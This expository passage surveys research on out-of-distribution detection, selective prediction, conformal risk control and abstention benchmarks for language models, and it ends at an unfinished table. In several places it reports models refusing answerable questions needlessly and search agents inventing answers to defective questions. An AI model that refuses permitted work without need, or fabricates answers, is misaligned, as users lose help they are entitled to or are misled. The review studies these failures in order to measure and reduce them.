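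Fine-tuning also removes information. Chen and colleagues tested how well they could recover a sentence's length, and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, from RoBERTa's internal representations as it learned to classify SST-2 reviews. Both became harder to recover as training went on, and detection of IMDB reviews got worse at the same time. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning discards background features. It also suggests that near-perfect detection of IMDB reviews may rely heavily on their length, since they are about twelve times as long as SST-2 reviews.

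Image models show the same trade-off. In Yang and colleagues' tests on single-domain images, a pretrained model wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from unseen classes in the same domain. They suggest first using the pretrained model to reject inputs from the wrong domain, then using a fine-tuned model to detect unseen classes among the rest.

Another way to recover background information is to use more of the fine-tuned network's internal activations. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) averages them over all tokens and layers. This raised the AUROC for detecting IMDB from 69.9% to 97.6%, but for unseen news classes only from 83.4% to 83.8%, so better general features evidently do little to help detect unseen classes.

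### The same scores on larger language models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison of confidence and distance on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They treated half of the banking intents and half of the travel intents in CLINC150 as unseen. Without fine-tuning, the largest model detected unseen travel intents with an AUROC of 97.6% by distance and 73.9% by confidence. For the smallest, the figures were 88.7% and 58.4%. This comparison favours distance, because a model that hasn't learned the intents has little basis for its confidence. Still, size clearly helped, and the largest model did well without the fine-tuning that RoBERTa needs for this task.

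Raw likelihood still has trouble with length in larger models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested it with Llama 2 and Mistral. With 20 Newsgroups as ordinary data, the AUROC for detecting the much shorter SST-2 reviews was about 1%. They replaced likelihood with a ratio of the probabilities that the model gives a text before and after fine-tuning on the ordinary data:

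$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{before}}(x)}{p_{\text{after}}(x)}$$

A short, common sentence is probable under both versions, so the effect of its length largely cancels in the ratio. The ratio therefore mainly reflects how much fine-tuning changed the text's probability, and a high ratio marks an input as OOD. The AUROC for SST-2 rose to between 99.5% and 100%, depending on the model.

On CLINC150, the ratio raised the AUROC of the smaller Llama model from 82.1% to 91.7%, but a distance score that used the intent labels reached 98.2%. Raw likelihood did much better here than in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, but the two studies used different models and only the GPT-2 score averaged over tokens, so the reason is unclear. On text-message spam, however, the ratio lowered the AUROC from 96.0% to 86.6%, perhaps because deliberate misspellings are improbable under both versions of the model.

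Zhang and colleagues also used questions from SQuAD 2.0, but only as examples of questions outside a specialist model's subject. They did not test whether a detector could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of about 21% when calculated from the question alone and about 74% when calculated for the model's answer given the question. The answer can reveal that a question is outside the model's subject. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the model divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and answered "30".

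Distance scores can also rank inputs backwards. Saghir measured how far a text was from a set of ordinary texts, using nine features of the activity inside Qwen3-0.6B. On hate speech, with text lengths matched, the AUROC was 44.4%, although a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same features. The hateful texts had a different average position from the ordinary ones, but they were more tightly clustered, so many had smaller distances than ordinary texts at the edges of their own group. Ironic tweets gave a similar AUROC of 43.5%. Ten other evaluations showed no clear reversal. On spam, the score worked as intended, with an AUROC of 74.2%. Reversing the score would improve detection of hate speech but worsen detection of spam, and a developer without labelled OOD examples can't tell in advance which case applies.

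## Answering only when the model is likely to be right

A model can often handle unusual inputs. The film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested was about as accurate on business reviews as on film reviews. A system could therefore abstain only when its answer is likely to be wrong, rather than whenever an input looks unfamiliar. This is called *selective prediction*. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied it in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) for systems that answer by copying a span from a passage.

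Selective prediction differs from identifying unanswerable questions. A question is unanswerable from a passage when no person or system could infer an answer from that passage. In selective prediction, a model should abstain whenever it would otherwise give a wrong answer, so which questions it should decline depends on the particular model.

Suppose an airline's page reads, "You may check one bag of up to 23 kg free of charge. A second bag costs 40 euros and may weigh up to 32 kg."

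| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the page | "What does a second bag cost?" Model: "40 euros" | "How heavy can my free bag be?" Model: "32 kg" |
| Unanswerable from the page | "What does a third bag cost?" Model: "No answer" | "What does a third bag cost?" Model: "40 euros" |

A selective predictor should withhold both wrong answers. An answerability detector should flag only the question about a third bag, because the page answers the one about the free bag. A better model would get the free bag's weight right, but no model could find the price of a third bag on this page.

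A model that always returns a span gets every unanswerable question wrong, so a perfect selective predictor would reject all of these questions, along with the model's other wrong answers. Real confidence scores are far less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system answers whenever its confidence $c$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$, and $\hat{y}$ is its answer and $y$ the right one, then

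$$\text{coverage} = P(c \geq \gamma), \qquad \text{risk} = P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid c \geq \gamma)$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.80, the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. With a threshold of 0.50, it answers eight and gets two wrong, so coverage rises to 80% and risk to 25%.

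Kamath and colleagues mainly report the highest coverage at which at least 80% of the answers are right. Here that coverage is 60%, with a threshold of 0.70. A perfect selector would answer the six questions that the model gets right and could also answer one that it gets wrong, for a coverage of 70%. An eighth answer would lower accuracy to 75%.

Language models trained to reply "I don't know" have no threshold to adjust, so each has only one coverage and one risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares their risks with those of thresholded models whose thresholds are set to give the same coverage.

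### Training a calibrator on other unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1, the version without unanswerable questions. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from an unfamiliar dataset. They did this with five such datasets, including news questions (NewsQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and Google searches (Natural Questions).

They also trained a *calibrator*, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities that BERT gave to any span. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test, because a developer can collect some unusual questions but can't foresee all of them. The results are averages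 over all 20 pairings of datasets.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw confidence, with the extra dataset added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT got about 60% of the mixed questions right, so even a perfect selector could answer at most about 75% of them (60/0.8) while staying 80% accurate. The calibrator closed a little under a third of the gap between raw confidence and that limit at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth of the corresponding gap at 90%.

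Raw confidence works poorly on a mix of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions because the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy on each. When BERT's confidence was 60%, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. With a single threshold, the model therefore answers too many unfamiliar questions. The calibrator had almost no advantage over raw confidence when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from unfamiliar data.

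Some of the calibrator's success probably comes from recognising which dataset a question came from. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, and removing it as a feature lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.7%. As extra datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped most with each other. No extra dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

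Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, tried to cover more possibilities by training a selector on many artificially altered versions of its training data, using images and medical scans. The selector abstains when the model's confidence estimate is unreliable, even if the model's top prediction is probably right. They acknowledge that the selector may not generalise to new kinds of change.

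Rejecting unfamiliar questions worked worse than using raw confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained the same random forest to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%. BERT answered between 40% and 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar datasets, and such a detector discards many of those correct answers.

### Why error detectors miss unanswerable questions

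Every test question was supposed to have an answer in its passage, so the right output was still a span and the shift was mainly a background shift. The 56.1% figure shows that a calibrator can recognise likely errors under such a shift, but it does not measure how well a calibrator handles questions for which no span is right.

The labels were imperfect, since TriviaQA's questions had been matched to passages automatically. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 TriviaQA questions on which the calibrator had rejected an answer marked correct, and in 25 of them the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. Abstaining on these was reasonable, but it lowered the calibrator's score.

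They then tested answerability directly, on 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They treated a question as unanswerable if confidence fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best score. The calibrator's exact-match score was 54.0%, compared with 53.1% for raw confidence and 48.9% for always abstaining. BERT was right on 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions, so it would have scored roughly 90% if it had perfectly separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

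Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions didn't help with selective prediction either. Kamath and colleagues conclude that identifying unanswerable questions and selective prediction are very different tasks. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to look answerable, so neither BERT's probabilities nor the length of the passage can be used to identify them.

The same problem occurs in newer but still small language models. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions from SelfAware, a dataset in which the unanswerable questions have no definite answer in any source. A classifier that used only the model's confidence in its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 64% to 84%, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 54% to 67%.

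Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reached 97% to 99% on answerability, but these scores may partly reflect how the questions are worded. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 87%, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources from the answerable ones and differ in vocabulary.

Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. On these questions, the models' confidence was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 50% to 58%, while their activations gave 69% to 73%. Asking the models whether the premise was sound gave 67% at best.

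A model told to point out false assumptions may also object to sound questions. When Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B this instruction, it objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Using the model's activations to choose which 35% of questions received the instruction reduced its objections to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

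A threshold that worked on test data does not guarantee any particular error rate later. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) addressed this for language models with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use held-out examples to guarantee a limit on errors. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a fairly easy-to-follow method.

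The developer chooses a target risk $\alpha$, say 10%, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the procedure picks a threshold that misses the target, say 5%. The model then answers a *calibration set*, a collection of held-out questions with known answers. Suppose that a given threshold accepts $n$ of its answers, of which $k$ are wrong. The observed risk $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method adds a margin:

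$$B = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 12 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed risk is 6% but the bound $B$ is 14.7%, so the threshold fails. If 120 of 2,000 are wrong, the observed risk is still 6%, but the bound drops to 8.7% and the threshold passes. The system uses the passing threshold that accepts the most answers. If none passes, the target can't be met with that model, confidence score and calibration set. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the proof divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

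When Llama-3.1-8B answered every question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it was wrong 27.1% of the time. With a tighter version of the bound and a target error rate of 10%, it answered 60.8% of the questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 39.1%. An older model, Vicuna-7B, was wrong 41% of the time, and Dong and Shinnou found no threshold that met the 5% target in any of 100 trials.

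Even a perfect selector would let Vicuna answer only about 62% of the questions (59/0.95) at that target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes the general point that if a model's ordinary error rate exceeds the target error rate, no method applied afterwards can meet it without heavy abstention.

A developer can also fix the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and then see how accurate those answers are. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, set a threshold so that the model answers at least a chosen share of questions, then calculate a lower bound on how often those answers are right. In their tests on six datasets, an average of 75% of the model's answers were right.

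The proofs need care because the same calibration data is used both to choose the threshold and to check it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to an earlier rule that picks the most permissive threshold that looks safe. The true risk under that rule can exceed the target even when future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The paper's corrected rule starts from a threshold with a verified safety margin and searches only a limited distance beyond it.

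### When the future differs from the calibration set

These guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. This holds if both are random samples of the same traffic. Dong and Shinnou ensured this by randomly splitting each dataset into calibration and test questions. The model must also stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) warns that a guarantee may not carry over even if only the settings used to run the model change.

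Suppose the airline's assistant has a risk of 9% on calibration questions, all of which its pages answer. Then the airline starts allowing third bags without updating the page. Soon a fifth of the answers that the assistant gives are about third bags, and all of those are wrong. Its risk is now

$$0.8 \times 9\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 27.2\%$$

A larger calibration set of the old questions would have measured the 9% more precisely, but it wouldn't have helped, because it would still have contained no questions about third bags.

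Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, accept that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they tested how often a risk limit holds in practice. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a numbered list of options. They set thresholds to keep the risk at or below 10%, then tested three training runs of each model on nine kinds of changed data. The risk exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger, so the limit often held when the list still contained a right option.

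They also removed the right option from the list, so that the only correct response was to abstain. On average, the models abstained on just 40% and 41% of these questions. The larger model's abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across the three training runs, so testing only one run could badly mislead a developer.

The system's safeguard applied a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs. In the run that Saeed and colleagues examined, it never detected a missing option, because it compared only the question's text with earlier text, and the question's text hadn't changed. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in conformal filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answer. These filters are not robust when the claims used to calibrate them differ from those they meet in use.

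Recalibration can help once the developer has examples of the new inputs. Saeed and colleagues gave the models requests from CLINC150 with 15 intents and a "none of the above" option, which was correct for half of the requests. Even after further training that included such requests, the larger model answered none of them with its original threshold. A new threshold, set with 160 labelled CLINC150 requests, let it answer 67% with a risk of 3.5%.

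A developer who expects unanswerable questions can include them in the calibration set and separately limit how many the system answers. Wagner required a system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most 50% of the wrong answers it would otherwise give to answerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test when it used one threshold for answerability, based on activations, and another for confidence. A single confidence threshold that met both limits kept 5. The test is tiny and the 50% limit is very loose. But because the 15% limit applies only to unanswerable questions, it still holds if they become more common, whereas a limit on overall risk may not. The 15% limit does not extend to kinds of unanswerable question missing from the calibration set.

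## Retrieved documents that do not contain the answer

In SQuAD 2.0, people chose the passage that went with each question, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program chooses the passages, so even a capable model can be given the wrong passages for an ordinary question.

*Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind. The developer builds a searchable index of a document collection, in this case Wikipedia. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the pages with BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to pages sharing words with the question, especially rare words. The program puts the highest-scoring pages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from those pages. A language model writes an answer and names the page it came from, or replies that the pages don't contain the answer. Many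 systems also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a passage can match a question without sharing its words.

A question can become unanswerable in three ways. The collection may lack the answer, for example if an airline has never published a rule about third bags. The search may miss a page that has the answer. Or it may return pages that contradict each other or state something false, such as an outdated price for a second bag.

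Retrieval often misses the relevant pages. For questions from Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues found that the ten highest-scoring pages included a relevant one only 55.7% of the time. The share rose to about 82% with 100 pages and 93.6% with 1,000. But most of the extra pages are irrelevant and can distract the model. The exact-match score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, rose from 55.9% with 50 pages to 57.2% with 100, then fell to 56.9% with 200.

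The model gets much the same input whether the collection lacks the answer or the search missed it. In both cases, the pages are on roughly the right topic but don't answer the question. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of pages without the relevant one, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing the reply "answer not found", made no significant difference.

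Newer models also often answer when the retrieved documents are insufficient. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on real questions from the logs of RAG systems in fields such as law, medicine and energy. In 227 cases, the documents were on topic but did not contain enough information to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often, in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused in 6.6%. In another 309 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, identified the conflict in 44.3% of them.

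### When the model already knows the answer

Wang and colleagues' paper includes the example question "pace maker is associated with which body organ". Almost any language model could answer "heart" even if the search returned nothing about pacemakers, but whether it should answer depends on its instructions. A general assistant that refuses such a question is unhelpful. An assistant for a company's travel policy should refuse to answer from memory, because the user wants to know what the current policy allows.

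Studies differ on whether a model is right to refuse when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. In RefusalBench, described next, models may not use outside knowledge, so a refusal is correct whenever the passages are not enough to answer the question. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal as an error if the model could have answered without the passages.

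### RefusalBench: damaging questions that models can answer

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with questions that models could answer, then damaged either the question or the passages. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, and kept only those that all their leading models had answered correctly. For a harder test, they took 100 questions from the GaRAGe dataset and gave each one ten passages, at most five of them relevant.

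They introduced six kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks what the bat weighs, and the passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the passage describes only the products |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, and it never had one |
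| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives two salaries out of fifty |
| Non-factual question | The question asks whether a company is a good investment, and the passage gives only its share price |

Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity the answer still follows from the text, and the model should give it. For example, a lake's area is given as approximately 100 km² and then as 98 km², and the question is whether it exceeds 90 km². At medium and high intensity the model should refuse. In a medium example, the temperature could reach 30°C according to one forecast but will not exceed 27°C according to another, and the question is whether it will exceed 28°C.

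Four language models made the changes by following a catalogue of 176 instructions. All four then checked every result, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. This left 1,600 tests with one passage and 1,506 with ten. A human expert examined 180 of each kind and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage tests and 88.3% of the ten-passage tests.

Some of the expected answers are still doubtful. One example of high-intensity ambiguity in the catalogue pairs the sentence "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away" with the question "What did the dog do?" The model is supposed to refuse. The sentence is hard to read, but its only grammatical meaning is that the dog ran away.

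The researchers tested more than 30 models in June and July 2025, including then-leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Amazon. They explained each defect in the prompt and gave it a code, and the model had to reply with either an answer or a code. A refusal counted as correct only if the code matched the defect.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on single passages, refusing for the right reason on 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. It answered about 11% of them, so it must have refused the other 16% or so for the wrong reason. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%.

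A wrong code is usually a milder failure than a wrong answer. Models often used the code for missing information when something else was wrong. They scored between 76% and 98% on questions where information was missing, but none scored above 31.1% on questions with the wrong level of detail. If someone asks for an average salary and is told that the documents don't contain enough information, the reply is still useful, although the researchers would mark it wrong.

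Needless refusals were a bigger problem. On the single-passage questions that remained answerable, the refusal rate ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 62.8% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 21.5% for o4-mini. Across the models, fewer missed refusals tended to go with more needless ones, as happens when a developer raises a confidence threshold. The long list of defects in the prompt may also have led models to look for problems in harmless text.

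Asking the models how sure they were would not have helped much. In a separate run on the single-passage questions, they chose the highest confidence level for at least 73% of their responses, and only 40% to 69% of those responses were correct.

### Irrelevant passages and what the model knows

To tell needless refusals from sensible ones, Zhou and colleagues first tested which questions each model could answer without any passages. They sampled 16 answers to each question and sorted the questions by how reliably the model got them right. They then repeated the questions with different mixes of passages, such as ten irrelevant ones, or one relevant and nine irrelevant. The irrelevant passages came from a search engine, so they resembled the question. The main tests used Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, in versions with about 7 billion parameters.

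They measured confidence by how often the sampled answers agreed. If 12 of 16 answers are "1998", the model's confidence in "1998" is 75%. Confidence is well calibrated if such answers are right 75% of the time. The Brier score measures the error, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

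On the English questions, the score was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 with ten passages of which one was relevant. With only irrelevant passages, the models were strongly overconfident, even on questions they reliably answered correctly without passages. Irrelevant passages affected calibration much less in Chinese, raising the score only from 0.250 to 0.261.

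The same irrelevant passages also made models refuse questions they could answer. The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B responded to the questions it had answered reliably enough in the first step to count as known.

| Passages supplied | Known questions refused | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 1.3% |

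Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of the confidence calculation, so a model can be both overconfident and too ready to refuse. Given ten irrelevant passages, the model refuses some questions, and on others its samples agree on an answer more often than that answer is right.

The refusals also had little to do with what the model knew. The published rates imply that, with ten irrelevant passages, Qwen refused about 37% of the questions it could not answer unaided and almost the same share of those it could. A single relevant passage stopped the refusals altogether, so the model was good at noticing when the passages contained the answer but bad at falling back on its own knowledge when they didn't.

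Training can increase or reduce needless refusals. One common method teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it previously got wrong. When the model was given ten irrelevant passages, this method raised needless refusals from 35.5% to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues then added irrelevant passages to the training examples, with the correct answer as the target whenever the model knew it, and needless refusals fell to 27.0%. But when a relevant passage was available, overall accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the untrained model, because the trained model sometimes refused even though the passage contained the answer.

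They also tried comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, and relying on the model's own knowledge where that knowledge seemed strong. For the model trained with irrelevant passages, this cut needless refusals from 46.2% under a single threshold to 17.6%. But they tested it only where every passage was irrelevant, which won't be known in advance when a system is in use.

### Search agents that invent an answer or never stop

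A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Searching again should help when the first search misses a page, but it can't help when the question is defective. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that each require a chain of two to five steps, one of which is impossible.

A question of this kind might be "Who designed the railway station in the city where the first woman to fly solo across the Atlantic retired after her 1937 flight around the world?" The first step leads to Amelia Earhart, but the second fails because she disappeared during that flight, so there is no such city. The defect in a benchmark question may come at the start, middle or end of the chain. It may be a false premise (as here), a fact that nobody knows, or a missing detail that the question needs to have a definite answer.

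The main measure is the *target-aware correct halting rate* (TCHR):

$$\text{TCHR} = \frac{\text{questions on which the agent declines for the intended reason}}{\text{all 889 questions}}$$

An agent can decline by refusing, asking for clarification, or qualifying its response so that it doesn't accept the question's defect. It must also identify the defect by disputing the false premise, saying which detail is missing, or recognising that the fact is not known. A refusal that is vague or given for another reason doesn't count, and neither does a run that ends without a response.

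Qwen3.5-397B had the best rate with search, at 42.9%. Xie and colleagues separate two main kinds of failure. The agent either accepts the defect and invents an answer, or uses all eight permitted searches without giving a final response. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | TCHR without search | TCHR with search | Invented an answer | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
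| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The last three columns cover the search runs, and the few remaining cases are refusals for a wrong or vague reason. Qwen3.6-27B invented answers far less often than GPT-5.4, but it was worse at declining, because more than half of its runs ran out of searches and ended with no response. Such runs waste time and money but don't tell the user anything false. The researchers did not ask the agent for a final reply at that point. A product could, but the agent might then invent an answer.

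Search lowered the rate for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, it caused failures in 20% to 67% of the cases the model had handled correctly without search, and corrected 4% to 17% of the cases it had mishandled.

When agents declined, they nearly always gave the right reason. GLM-5.1 declined only 125 times, but it identified the defect in 123 of those responses. The difficulty seems to be deciding to stop. Depending on the model, agents kept searching in 12% to 58% of the runs where they had already found or stated enough to justify declining. Agents also caught defects more easily at the end of the chain, where there was no later step to move on to. Qwen3.5-397B correctly declined 55.4% of questions with a defect there, compared with about 30% of questions with an earlier defect.

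Missing details were the hardest defect for every model, and no rate exceeded 11.6%. Agents tended to fill in a plausible detail and carry on.

The researchers did not instruct these agents to abstain and turned off the models' extended reasoning, so a carefully configured product might do better. The benchmark has no answerable questions, so it can't measure needless refusals. Small differences between models also mean little because the labels are imperfect. In a manual check, 80 of 89 questions met the main quality criteria, and the language model's judgments of outcomes matched people's in 75 of 86 cases.

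### Telling the model to abstain

The simplest remedy is a prompt instruction to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, none of them contained the answer, and in another, one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, in a passage for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's and left the rest unchanged.

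When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

The models were instructed to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and the altered passage did. Without passages, the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no way to detect that the name was wrong. A model that answered "Anne Archer" after being told to use only the passages had followed its instructions.

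Setiawan also had the models answer each question a second time without passages. If a model was confident in the second answer and it conflicted with the first, the system abstained. In another version, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the second answer.

| Method | Misleading questions answered | Needless abstention with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
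| Instruction and reasoning | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Comparison of the two answers | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check of passages against the unaided answer | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly under the plain instruction, so its first entry is zero. Both checks lose many good answers because they rely on the small models' unreliable memories even when the passages are correct. Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tests, not as methods ready for use.

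Instructions work better for visible contradictions than for unanswerable questions. In the EnterpriseRAG tests, all 13 models recognized conflicts better when prompts included explicit rules for handling the evidence, but only two refused significantly more unanswerable questions. The researchers tested prompts with and without such rules on different questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gain.

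### Checking whether the answer follows from the evidence

A system can also check the evidence in a separate step before it answers. In a method that Joren and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model scores whether the passages contain sufficient context to answer the question. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a check can pass when the model is answering from memory, because a familiar name in the passage can trigger recall of a fact.

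Their own method replaces the names. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages, and swaps each for an invented one of the same type. It makes three such copies, or "twin worlds", and the model answers the question in each. The program then turns any invented names in the answers back into the originals and counts how many of the three agree with the model's original answer:

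$$s = \frac{\text{number of twin answers that agree}}{3}$$

The system abstains if $s$ is below 0.60, so at least two of the three answers given with invented names must match the original answer. One test question asks what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. With Bale's real name, the model answers "winger". With invented names, it answers "winger" once and twice finds no information, so $s$ is 0.33 and the system abstains.

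The next table compares how often GPT-5.1 abstained under each method. Every question in FaithEval is unanswerable from its passages, so a high rate is good there. MIRAGE and HotpotQA serve as the answerable sets, where a low rate is good.

| Method | FaithEval | MIRAGE | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Instruction to abstain | 38.7% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Sufficient-context check | 70.7% | 49.6% | 14.3% |
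| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Twin Worlds caught about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficient-context check and abstained far less often on answerable ones. It did less well when compared with human judgement. In a sample of 200 questions from MIRAGE and HotpotQA, it abstained on 81% of those that people judged unanswerable and on 14% of those they judged answerable.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of 200 hard unanswerable questions, compared with 11% for the sufficient-context check. They chose these questions partly because that check had rated the evidence as sufficient, so it was bound to do badly. The result supports the claim that the two methods catch different errors more than the claim that Twin Worlds is six times as good.

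Twin Worlds needs at least four model calls per question, and it suits questions about named things better than questions about topics such as mathematics or procedures. It would also probably accept the passage that wrongly credits Anne Archer with Tami Lynn's song, because after the names change, the passage still supports whichever name has replaced Archer's, so the answers would agree. To catch that error, the system would need another source that names the real singer.

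## Reasoning models on unanswerable questions: AbstentionBench

A question can lack an answer even when there are no documents to search. For example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram might ask a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, may be worse than ordinary models at noticing what is missing. On *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark that researchers at Meta released in June 2025, two reasoning models abstained on far fewer unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were built from.

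### Six reasons to abstain

The researchers shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention is the right response to at least some questions, including SQuAD 2.0. They added three datasets of their own, bringing the benchmark to 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six scenarios.

| Scenario | What is wrong | Example |
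|---|---|---|
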